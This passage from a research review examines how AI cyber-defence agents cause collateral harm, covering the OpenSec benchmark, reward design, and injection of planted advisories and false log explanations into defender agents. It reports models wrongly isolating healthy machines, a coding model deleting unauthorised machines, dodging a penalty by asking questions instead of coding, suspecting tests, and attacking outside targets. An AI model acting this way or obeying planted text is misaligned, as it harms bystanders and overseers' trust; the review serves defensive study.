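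Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, moved to a network of 33 components. Their system recovered it in 86% to 90% of trials, depending on the attack, compared with 60% to 72% for the best of the larger models. The cost of an action is

*c* = (number of compromised machines not yet recovered) × (time the action takes)

If two machines are compromised and an action lasts 60 seconds, the cost is 120, whether the other 31 components keep working or all go offline. Each machine in this model is either "safe" or "compromised", so a healthy server that nobody can reach still counts as safe, and the cost again leaves out harm to unaffected services.

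Such harm could easily occur because the system infers what the attacker did and then recovers the machines it identifies as compromised. In the simplest of the three attacks, the attacker had not used about 22% of the inferred techniques. Such a mistake could send the agent to a healthy machine, although the system replays the inferred attack in the copy to catch mismatches. Planning also took 80 to 107 minutes on average, which is too slow to stop an intruder who can steal data within minutes.

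A copy of the network would be a good place to measure collateral harm. Gao and colleagues already compare the state of services in the copy with that of services in the real network when they check the inferred attack. Testing every healthy service in the copy before and after each proposed action would show which ones the action interrupted, and the planner could count those interruptions against the action.

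### Advice to a reinforcement learner

A language model can also supply examples of good responses to a different agent while that agent is learning by trial and error. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, tried this in the first two CAGE challenges. A small policy network learned to defend the simulated network in the usual way. After every ten batches of experience, the program described recent setbacks to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asked which remedy it would apply to each affected machine. The policy then earned a bonus for choosing a recommended action:

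new reward = *r* + 0.01 · *w*

The weight *w* is 1 for the recommended action and between 0.15 and 0.5 for related ones. After training, the developers discard the language model, so the defender runs as fast as any other small policy.

The advice sped up learning. Against B-line, the direct attacker in CAGE 2, the advised agent scored −61.3 after 100,000 steps and the ordinary agent scored −89.7. By 300,000 steps the gap had shrunk, with scores of −17.9 and −21.5. Against Meander, the other attacker, the advised agent's final score was −28.6 and the ordinary agent's was −30.4.

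In CAGE 2, these scores reflect unnecessary disruption only through a flat one-point penalty for each restore. Martinez and colleagues don't report how many restores the agents made. Because the reward never adds points, the advised agent's score of −17.9 means it averaged at most 17.9 restores per episode, while the ordinary agent averaged at most 21.5. These limits don't show which agent restored more machines.

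The advice favours intervention. In CAGE 2 the language model can recommend analysing a machine, removing malicious processes or restoring it, but not leaving it alone. If an attack has spread to a machine that the latest advice does not mention, the program sets the recommendation to "restore" at full weight. The bonus is a hundredth of the restore penalty, so it is unlikely to make a needless restore worthwhile, though it may influence an agent that is still exploring.

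The language model also has little chance to advise restraint, because the program asks it about machines that an attack has just spread to. The program identifies these machines from the breakdown of the simulator's reward, which deducts points for real break-ins but not for false alerts. To teach restraint this way, Martinez and colleagues would have to add "leave alone" to the permitted advice and include false alerts among the cases they send to the model.

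### Rewriting a pair

In a hypothetical training pair, the input is the payroll alert and the target answer is "Isolate the server and block the source of the scan." A developer could replace this pair with three that have the same alert but different evidence.

| Evidence in the input | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the alert | Leave the server running. Check where the scan came from, which account logged in and what the backup schedule says. |
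| The scan came from the monitoring server at its usual time. The backup account logged in and only copied files to the backup store. | Take no action on the server. Record the alert as benign. |
| A backup was due, but the account that logged in is an hour old and is sending files to an unknown outside address. | Isolate the server and tell the payroll office. |

The last pair is there to stop the model from learning to reduce its loss by ignoring any alert that coincides with a backup.

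The recovery states need rewriting too. For the benign case, the developer should mark all six stages as complete, since there is no attack to contain. The planner can then finish without touching the server. Gao and colleagues already mark the stages this way for healthy machines in the 33-component network.

This change could reverse the planner's earlier choice. Let *q* be the predicted chance that the logs will show the alert to be false. If the agent examines the logs while the server runs, a false alarm needs no further steps and a real attack needs five more, so the expected total is 1 + 5(1 − *q*). If it isolates the server first, a false alarm needs one more step to reconnect the server and a real attack needs four more, so the expected total is 1 + *q* + 4(1 − *q*). Examining first takes fewer steps on average whenever *q* is above 50%. For an alert that is false nine times out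 of ten, the totals are 1.5 and 2.3 steps. The planner would show restraint even though it still counts only steps, provided the model has learned how often such alerts are false.

The model has to learn that proportion from the training data. If half the payroll alerts in the training set are real attacks but only a tenth are real on the live network, the model will expect too many attacks when the evidence is unclear. A developer could generate thousands of benign cases from a few hundred handwritten ones, as Hammar and colleagues did for attacks, but the proportions would then be the developer's guess. If the generating model tended to over-react, the answers it wrote would too.

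Records of real decisions would be better, but two public resources that come close don't supply them. *SecRespond*, a benchmark for AI agents, provides disk snapshots and security-software output, but each case starts from a machine that an attacker has already compromised, so leaving it alone is never right. A method described for Slips, an intrusion detection system, generates judgements about the cause and risk of the system's alerts for training language models. Those judgements could help a model recognise a harmless cause, but they don't record what an analyst chose to do.

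Security teams choose not to act whenever they close an alert as a false alarm. But analysts miss some intrusions, so a closed ticket doesn't prove that doing nothing was correct. Before using the ticket as an example of correct inaction, someone would need to check weeks later that no intrusion had come to light on that machine.

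## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model when not to act?

Unlike an analyst closing a ticket, the developer of a simulator knows exactly which machines the attacker controls. Reinforcement learning on simulated incidents could therefore teach a language model restraint without examples of correct inaction, provided the scoring rewards holding back. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents an environment for measuring this restraint and describes an attempt to train a small model in it.

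### A 15-step incident

Each OpenSec episode is one incident, and the defender has 15 steps to deal with it. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out of the network. A second language model plays the attacker but can choose only moves that fit the current stage of the attack.

The defender can search the logs or open emails and alerts. It can contain a threat by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. Every item of evidence has a label that shows how far to trust it. Every scenario includes text the attacker has planted to mislead the defender, such as a fake security advisory.

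| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each correct detail about the attack | +1 |
| Each detail left as unknown | −0.5 |
| Containing a real target | +1 |
| Wrongful containment | −0.5 |
| Acting on planted text | −2 |
| Each step taken | −0.1 |
| Failing to contain the attack | 0 |

The defender earns containment points only for actions it takes, so recommending in its report that somebody isolate the server earns none.

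### What eight models did

Barnes first ran four leading models through 40 episodes each. The models wrongly contained something in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. Barnes later published results for eight models, and the highest rate rose to 97.5%. In the table below, the third column of figures is the first minus the second.

| Model | Episodes with any containment (of 40) | With wrongful containment | With only real targets contained | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
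|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 72% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 1 | 63% | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 11 | 54% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 7 | 43% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 39% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 7 | 38% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 15 | 35% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 27% | 10.6 |

Every episode contained a real attack, although Barnes describes these as episodes the models "should have left alone". The models usually found the right target and then acted against something else as well. GPT-5.2, for example, took about 0.45 wrong actions for every right one, so roughly two-thirds of its containment actions were correct. When it made mistakes, it tended to isolate the machine that an attacker would typically move to next, and to block harmless billing and human-resources sites, which payroll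 staff at a real company might well need.

Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with wrongful containment of the original four models (18), but it took no containment action at all in another 15. In those 15, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted its report, and the attacker always reached the exfiltration stage (trying to send the data out). In the remaining 7 episodes, Sonnet 4.5 acted and contained only real targets. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode and also contained only real targets in 7, so Sonnet 4.5 spared more bystanders only by letting more attacks run.

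The 15 lost episodes don't measure how much harm inaction would cause on a real network, because OpenSec's attacker is built to keep advancing unless someone stops it. Barnes also doesn't report how often the attacker reached exfiltration when Sonnet 4.5 did act.

Acting later didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2 Codex made its first containment at about step 4, as early as GPT-5.2, yet it had the most episodes in which it contained only real targets.

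The test conditions may have made the models look worse than they were. According to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), Barnes ran each model on its default settings, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not reason before replying, but Kimi K2.5 did. With only forty episodes, a figure like 45% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all eight, and nobody appears to have published OpenSec results for them, so the table is best read as a record of early 2026.

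Barnes suggests that the models follow a playbook learned from security texts, since all eight opened with the same three look-ups in every scenario. Barnes also suspects that later training rewarded them for being helpful but not for holding back. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment can't test them. A third suggestion is that Anthropic's published principles for its models made Sonnet 4.5 cautious, but this fits the table poorly because the two models with the most wrongful containment also came from Anthropic.

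### Planted evidence

The planted text came in three kinds. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. Fake advisories and forged log entries, which resemble what an analyst reads every day, succeeded in 15% to 25% of episodes for six of the models, 42.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for Opus 4.6. More elaborate text, in several steps or several languages, succeeded in up to 15%.

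These figures may overstate how often the models were fooled. OpenSec counts the defender as fooled when it makes a tool call containing something, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. As Barnes states it, the rule covers every tool, so a defender that reads a fake advisory about a domain and searches the logs to check it would seem to count as fooled, just like one that blocks the domain. If so, training on this score would deduct 2 points for a check that a careful analyst should make.

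### What the trained model learned

Barnes trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on these scores. After training, the model contained something in 75% of episodes and contained something wrongly in 70%, so it contained only real targets in 5%. It contained a real target in 47.5% of episodes, acted on planted text in 37.5% and submitted a report in 25%.

Barnes concludes that the training made the model act more often without making it more accurate. The results don't establish this, because they compare the trained model with Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, rather than with the same small model before training. We know that the trained model lacked restraint, but not whether the training made it more or less restrained.

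The reward gave it little reason to hold back. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls the payroll server, and let *k* be the penalty for a wrongful containment. The expected score for isolating the server is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *k*

Doing nothing scores 0, so isolating the server pays whenever

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With OpenSec's penalty of 0.5, a defender that maximises this score should isolate the payroll server whenever the chance that it is compromised exceeds one-third, even if it is probably healthy.

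| Penalty for wrongful containment | Confidence above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

If the alternative is to stop, the 0.1-point penalty for an extra step raises OpenSec's threshold from 33% to 40%.

The small penalty also discourages checking. Suppose one log search, which deducts 0.1 points, would settle whether the attacker controls the server. At confidence *p* that the attacker does, isolating at once has an expected score of 1.5*p* − 0.6, including the deduction for the step. Searching first, and isolating only if the search confirms the attack, scores 0.9*p* − 0.1. Above a confidence of 83%, skipping the search scores better, even though the isolation would be wrong up to one time in six. With a penalty of 19, searching first scores better up to a confidence of 99.5%.

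OpenSec weakens restraint further by capping the penalties. According to the leaderboard, the cap is 1 point for each type of action, which a defender reaches after two wrongful isolations. After that, a wrongful isolation loses the defender only the 0.1 points for the step, so the threshold drops from 40% to 10% and the defender has less reason to be careful.

Raising the penalty for wrongful isolation would not fix the problem unless the developer also removed the cap. If the penalty were 19 but the cap stayed at 1, the first wrongful isolation would still deduct only 1 point, so the threshold would be 50% before step penalties instead of the intended 95%. Every later isolation would incur only the step penalty.

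The larger models' scores show the same weakness. GPT-5.2 averaged more points than Sonnet 4.5 (3.07 against 2.37), even though it wrongly contained something in nearly twice as many episodes. Barnes warns that the total score is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model.

The trained model's behaviour also fits the arithmetic. If each episode with a right or wrong containment involved just one such action, containment added an average of 0.475 − 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.13 points per episode, before per-step penalties. That is a small gain, but with an uncapped penalty of 19, the same behaviour would lose about 12.8 points per episode.

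This doesn't prove that the penalty was the cause. Barnes did not try other values, and a model this small may have been bad at telling which machines the attacker had reached. The training method may also have contributed, because it rescales each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together. A penalty of 2 for acting on planted text therefore doesn't necessarily carry more weight than a penalty of 0.5 for wrongful containment.

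### Proposed repairs

Barnes proposes several changes to the training but has not tested any of them. The most direct gives the defender a bonus for checking trusted evidence about a target before containing it, and a penalty for acting without checking.

The table of eight models gives some reason to doubt that a bonus for checking evidence would help. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 checked evidence most often and also had the most episodes with wrongful containment, while Kimi K2.5 checked least and tied for the fewest. The measure records whether the defender looked up trusted evidence about the target, but not whether that evidence pointed to an attack. A defender could open a log showing an ordinary backup on the payroll server, isolate the server anyway and collect the bonus. A larger penalty for wrongful containment would encourage checking without this loophole, because the defender would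 gain from a search only if it used the result.

Another proposal is to penalise missed threats, but only once the model has learned to choose the right targets. The order matters because such a penalty pushes the model towards acting. If missing a real attack costs *m* points, isolating the server pays whenever

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k* + *m*)

With *k* at 0.5 and *m* at 1, the threshold falls from 33% to 20%. To keep a 95% threshold, the developer would have to double the penalty for wrongful containment from 19 to 38.

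With a penalty of 19, a model that is right half the time would lose an average of 9 points for each containment. It could quickly learn never to contain anything, and then it would get no further practice at choosing targets. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model becomes more accurate would probably be safer.

Cursor, which sells programming software, penalised its coding model for edits that users didn't want. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), the model learned to avoid the penalty by asking clarifying questions instead of writing code, and its rate of editing fell sharply. A security team could easily mistake a defence agent with the same habit for a careful one until an attack got through.

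Barnes also suggests fine-tuning the model on examples of good responses before reinforcement learning begins. The closest thing to a test of this is *Janus (AdaptShield)*, which reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way to defend a simulated network of four machines. The model scored 0.90 on the hardest task, which used a kind of network it had not been trained on, compared with 0.18 for a hand-written defender. The two-stage method can evidently produce a capable small defender. But the task tests how well the model adapts when an attacker changes strategy, and an overall score doesn't show how many healthy machines the model contained.

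### Teaching coding agents to leave things alone

Developers of general-purpose coding agents have more experience training against a related harm. A programmer may edit files while an agent is working on them, and the agent may undo those edits or delete them while tidying up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also instructed the agent to ask the user about such conflicts.

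OpenAI later reported two tests of the result in its system card for GPT-5.5. One measures how often an agent avoids destructive actions. The other uses long tasks in which the agent has to undo its own changes but keep the user's.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work in long tasks | Undid its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
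| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of these models trained with the simulated user, improved by 12 points on the first test but got worse on the second. Evidently, what it learned about leaving a user's edits alone during ordinary work didn't carry over to a long clean-up. OpenAI then trained its agents directly on that situation, and GPT-5.5 did much better, though it still damaged the user's work in more than 40% of these deliberately hard cases.

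The scores for these models reflect cautious instructions as well as training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to do without the extra instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, avoided overwriting the user's work in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5 when OpenAI reran the test. An agent that did nothing would do well on this score, but the same card also gives a stricter one, which counts a case only if the agent also completed the task correctly. Both models scored 44% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore left the user's work intact but failed to complete the task correctly in at least 39% of cases.

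GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved destructively more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's simulations of everyday use inside the company. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentary on cases in which the model deleted users' files, gives the rates as 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes one incident in which a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and force-deleted working files. A cyber defence agent would make a similar mistake if it couldn't find a compromised server and isolated a different one instead.

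The next generation did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions designed to cause accidents. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when it must ask the user first. The table shows the two results most closely related to collateral harm, as a percentage of cases.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
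|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, without the policy | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, with the policy | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Requiring confirmation eliminated Sol's destructive actions but didn't reduce its service disruptions. One possible reason is that a model requests confirmation only for actions it identifies as risky, and it may not identify that a routine change will take down a service. The numbers are too small to tell whether this is the reason.

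OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it could have behaved better in some cases because it thought it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

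Anthropic's models show a similar trend. On a test of destructive actions, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that destructive actions and needless refusals both fell substantially from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which suggests that a model can become less destructive without simply doing less.

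Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were wrong when it took them, so better recognition of harm alone would not have prevented them.

In an experiment on Mythos Preview, researchers strengthened patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with particular moods and traits. Strengthening patterns linked to calm made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while strengthening those linked to frustration or caution had the opposite effects. If the same holds for network defence, giving a model time to reason before each containment could reduce wrongful ones, and the OpenSec results for models that did no reasoning may be too pessimistic.

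### From files to servers

OpenAI's training method would be easy to adapt for a cyber defender. An administrator who logs in at night, or a backup job that copies salary records during an attack, would replace the simulated user who edits files. The defender would earn a reward if this legitimate work continued without interruption. The developer would know the work was innocent because they had added it to the simulation. OpenAI's stricter score would also carry over, with an episode counting as a success only if the defender stopped the attack and cut off nobody else.

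There is less reason to expect a model trained to be careful with files to be careful with servers. Opus 4.6 passed about 92% of Anthropic's tests of destructive actions, yet it had the worst record of the eight models in OpenSec, with wrongful containment in 39 of 40 episodes. The tests differ in many ways, including how much reasoning the model did, but doing well on Anthropic's tests doesn't guarantee doing well in OpenSec.

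The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These were attack exercises, so the rates don't apply directly to a defensive agent, but they suggest that operators should list the systems such an agent must not touch instead of relying on general training to protect them.

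Pausing is also safer for a coding agent than for a cyber defence agent. If a coding agent stops to ask about an unexpected edit, the files stay as they are, but an intruder can keep working while a defence agent waits for an answer. Training that rewards an agent for leaving things alone would therefore need to include real attacks and penalise the agent for waiting too long.

According to *Claude Code*, another third-party summary, Anthropic urged outside users not to deploy Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. That warning applies to a defender that can wipe and reinstall machines, but may not apply to one that can only isolate them, since somebody can reconnect an isolated machine.

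Running newer models through OpenSec would be an easy way to test whether restraint carries over. Barnes has already tested GPT-5.2 Codex, the version before OpenAI introduced the simulated user, and has published the scenarios and scoring program. If GPT-5.3-Codex and its successors limited containment to real targets in many more than 15 of 40 episodes, that would suggest some carry-over, although general improvements in the models could also explain it. A better test would train two copies of one model, one with innocent users working during the attack and one without, and compare how often each copy cut off innocent users.

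## Can adversarial training stop attackers from provoking harmful responses?

An attacker can take down a payroll server without breaking into it by making it look compromised, so that the defence agent isolates it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) lists this as one of three goals for an attacker facing a language model that recommends responses. It adds that this is especially harmful with industrial equipment, where a wrong action can endanger people. The attacker may want the outage itself, or may want to distract the defender from a real intrusion elsewhere.

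The threat exists because attackers write some of the evidence, such as names, addresses and requests recorded in logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that even decoys, which usually disturb no users, give attackers another place to leave text that a defence agent will read. An analyst may then believe a fabricated sign of compromise because the agent's other findings are sound.

Adversarial training could teach a defender to resist provocations by pitting it against a simulated attacker that searches for them. Nobody appears to have tried this with an attacker rewarded for harming bystanders, and ordinary adversarial training could easily miss such harm.

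### What a simulated attacker looks for

In the simplest version, the attacker's score is the defender's score with the sign reversed. If *π* is the defender's policy, *ρ* is the attacker's and *J*(*π*, *ρ*) is the defender's expected total reward, training looks for

max over *π* of min over *ρ* of *J*(*π*, *ρ*)

This is the policy that does best against its own worst opponent.

An attacker trained this way will try to harm bystanders only to the extent that its reward includes that harm. With the CAGE 2 penalties, it would gain one point for provoking a needless restore of the payroll server and ten points for each step in which it disrupts the operational server. It would have no reason to provoke a restore of the payroll server on pay day rather than a restore of an idle machine.

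In practice, the attacker may not gain even that one point. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes the CAGE 2 attacker's reward as the defender's penalties, excluding the restore penalty. Under that reward, provoking a restore is worthless to the attacker unless it helps with the break-in.

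### An objective that targets provoked harm

The remedy is to put the harm into the score that the two sides are fighting over. Let *L* be the damage from the attack, *H* the hours of service that uninvolved people lose because of the defender's actions, and *w* the number of points for each lost hour. The objective becomes

max over *π* of min over *ρ* of E[−*L* − *wH*]

Suppose the attacker can break into an unused test server and use it to reach other machines, or plant false evidence that a healthy payroll server is compromised. The defender can isolate a machine on the first alert or check the alert first. The numbers are invented.

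| Defender | Attacker breaks into the test server | Attacker frames the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates on the first alert | *L* = 2, *H* = 0 | *L* = 0, *H* = 12 |
| Checks first | *L* = 5, *H* = 0 | *L* = 0, *H* = 0 |

If *w* is 0, the attacker gains nothing from framing, so it always breaks in. The defender learns to isolate on the first alert, because doing so loses it 2 points instead of 5. Its final score of −2 doesn't show that a real attacker could exploit this response to cut off payroll for 12 hours.

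A flat penalty of one point per isolation doesn't help. The defender that isolates at once would lose 3 points to a break-in and 1 to framing. The one that checks first would lose 6 to a break-in, because it eventually isolates the test server, and 0 to framing. The attacker still does better by breaking in, so the defender still does better by isolating at once.

If *w* is 1, isolating at once can lose 12 points, while checking first loses at most 5, so a defender that must always make the same choice should check first. It can do better by choosing at random. If it isolates at once a third of the time and checks first otherwise, it loses an average of 4 points whichever attack it faces.

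If the weight *w* is below one-sixth, framing is worth less than 2 points to the attacker, so the attacker goes back to breaking in and the defender goes back to isolating on the first alert. A designer who sets the weight too low will therefore see no framing in training and may wrongly conclude that the defender resists it.

Real networks allow too many policies to list in a table, so researchers build the table gradually. *CyGym* (2025) and *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) both use versions of double oracle, which starts with a few policies on each side and works out the best mixture for each. It then trains a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new defender against the attacker's, adds both to the table, and repeats until neither side can improve.

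In the example, the search could start with a defender that isolates at once and an attacker that breaks in. If *w* is 1, the attacker soon finds that framing gains it 12 points instead of 2, and the defender responds by learning to check first. If *w* is 0, the search stops immediately. Double oracle is guaranteed to reach the solution of the full game only if each new policy is the best possible reply. Reinforcement learning finds approximate replies, so it could miss a provocation that a human attacker would think of.

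The simulator also has to let the attacker provoke the defender. The CAGE 2 attacker can scan, exploit and disrupt machines, but it can't plant false evidence on an innocent one, so changing only the reward would uncover few provocations.

### Trident's attacks on fixed defenders

Most learned defenders have been trained and tested against scripted attackers. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, August 2026) measured what happens when the attacker adapts. A 7-billion-parameter language model read summaries of earlier attacks and proposed a strategy, which a second model turned into a program. The program ran against a trained defender, and reinforcement learning improved the first model based on the results. The program could change which machines the standard CAGE 4 attacker targeted, which actions it favoured and how it handled new information.

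| CAGE 4 defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against Trident | Increase in points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (the KEEP design) | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL, first version | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Five separately trained defenders | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

Losses grew by an average of 628%. This figure is an average of percentages, so small starting losses push it up. In absolute terms, losses grew by about 720 to 1,880 points. All four defenders still scored far better than −6,593, the score for doing nothing against the standard attacker.

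The results are good evidence of brittleness, because the defenders lost much of the benefit of their training when the attacker changed only its tactics. They also show that a learned attacker is not always hard to defend against. When Masukawa and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement learner as the attacker, losses rose by an average of only 36%. The second version of H-MARL did much better against it than against the scripted attacker, scoring −315.

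The results don't show how many users the defenders harmed. The CAGE 4 score combines users' losses with other damage from the attack, and either the attacker or the defender may cause a user to lose work. Trident's attacker earned points for scanning machines, gaining access and disrupting services, but none for provoking the defender. The extra losses may therefore come mostly from successful attacks. In the earlier audit of CAGE 4, a harsher attacker greatly increased H-MARL Expert's losses but barely changed its number of restores.

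A defender's score can fall sharply without any user losing service. In a test in a second simulator, CyberWheel, the defender's reward fell by more than 99%, from 4,575 to 36. That reward reflects the defender's success in catching the attacker with decoys, and the attacker had learned to abandon machines on which its exploits kept failing.

Masukawa and colleagues kept every defender frozen, as Silva did when testing constrained defenders against a learning attacker. They suggest that future work train defenders against Trident.

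### Retraining the defender

Potteiger and colleagues did take that step in October 2026. They gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities, flooding a machine with traffic and breaking in stealthily. The defender's monitoring detects the stealthy break-in 10% of the time instead of 95%. They first trained an attacker to use these abilities against a frozen copy of KEEP, then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripted ones, B-line and Meander. The table gives KEEP's average scores over 1,000 episodes.

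| New abilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Retraining clearly helped against the attacker used in the retraining. Before retraining, the attacker with both new abilities disrupted the operational server in 63% of steps, which accounts for about 630 of the 894 points. After retraining, it almost never did so.

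Retraining made KEEP perform worse against the old attackers. It had scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander, and afterwards it lost between 2 and 10 points more. Potteiger and colleagues call this marginal, but its importance depends on what caused the loss. Neither scripted attacker ever disrupted the operational server, so the extra loss must come from restores, which interrupt users, or from intruders on other machines. The results don't separate the two, so KEEP may now interrupt users more often.

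The flooding result is the closest these experiments come to provocation. With flooding, the attacker went from never disrupting the operational server to disrupting it in 43% of steps, even though flooding should slow the attack down because the attacker cannot advance on a machine while flooding it. The most likely explanation is that the flood misled KEEP, since the attacker earned a reward for flooding at least three machines as a distraction before moving on. Flooding gave no such advantage against CardiffUni, the defender that won CAGE 2.

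After retraining, the distraction no longer worked on KEEP. This suggests a defender can learn to resist a provocation it has practised against. But the attacker's reward depended on the floods, not on any needless response to them, and the final test used the same attacker as the training. A harder test would train a new attacker against the retrained defender.

Game-theoretic training repeats that cycle many times. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied double oracle to cyber defence and extended it so that several learning methods can propose new policies in each round. They also added a form of reward shaping to speed up learning, because each round is slow. They aimed to train defenders that cope with varied attacks and to compare those defenders fairly, not to reduce disruption. *PoolFlip* (2025) reports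 that defenders trained by a related method could respond to a wide range of evolving attackers. However, its game doesn't model the computer network, so it can't show which users a response would cut off.

### False evidence

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) studied attacks on the training of a learned defender. The defender protected a critical server in a network of 100 machines, mainly by isolating other machines. Its reward fell with every machine that could no longer reach the server. In the harder of two set-ups, the best policy kept 82 machines connected.

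The attacker then falsified up to four readings per training step, making two healthy machines look compromised and two compromised ones look healthy. Under the strongest version of this attack, nearly every defender lost the critical server. Han and colleagues countered it by searching for the readings an attacker would most likely have changed and reversing them. This cut the share of defenders that lost the server to below 30% on average. The countermeasure rarely did harm when there was no attack, but it made training much slower.

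False explanations, as well as false readings, can mislead an agent built on a language model. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT services. They simulated an outside attacker with no special access who caused errors that the system would log. The logged text contained a plausible but false cause and a harmful "repair", such as returning a program to an older version with known security holes.

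The agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 trials. The rate was 96% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 84% with its GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced both, so today's agents may resist better. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked, which fits the OpenSec finding that realistic planted evidence is more dangerous. Two detectors of malicious prompts, from Microsoft and Meta, caught none of the false explanations, and a third caught 15%.

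Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends marked test inputs to the system and records where they appear in the logs. Once the agent is running, the defence replaces any text from outsiders in those places with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still follow one user through the logs.

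This stopped every attack in the tests. On 12 ordinary faults with three attempts each, the agent succeeded 18 times without the defence and 17 times with it. Thirty-six runs are too few to rule out a somewhat larger drop in success, and the tests counted solved faults rather than interruptions to healthy services. The defence can fail if the operator misses a place where outsiders can write, or if the attacker has tampered with the agent's tools.

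Hiding the attacker's words has a more basic limit against provoked isolation, because it doesn't hide the attacker's actions. If an attacker makes a healthy payroll server look like the source of a scan, the log entry contains no false explanation to remove, and the defender still sees a suspicious server. Hiding text may also remove more useful evidence in security work than in fault repair, because a web address or file name chosen by an attacker is often the best evidence of a real attack.

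Comparing independent sources of evidence addresses this problem more directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends this and proposes measuring how often an agent applies the wrong remedy when some of its signals are false. Measuring that rate on healthy machines would come close to measuring provoked harm. An approved list of commands, the safeguard in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation*, helps less. If the list includes "isolate", an attacker can still provoke the agent into isolating the wrong machine, unless the list also restricts which machines the agent may isolate.

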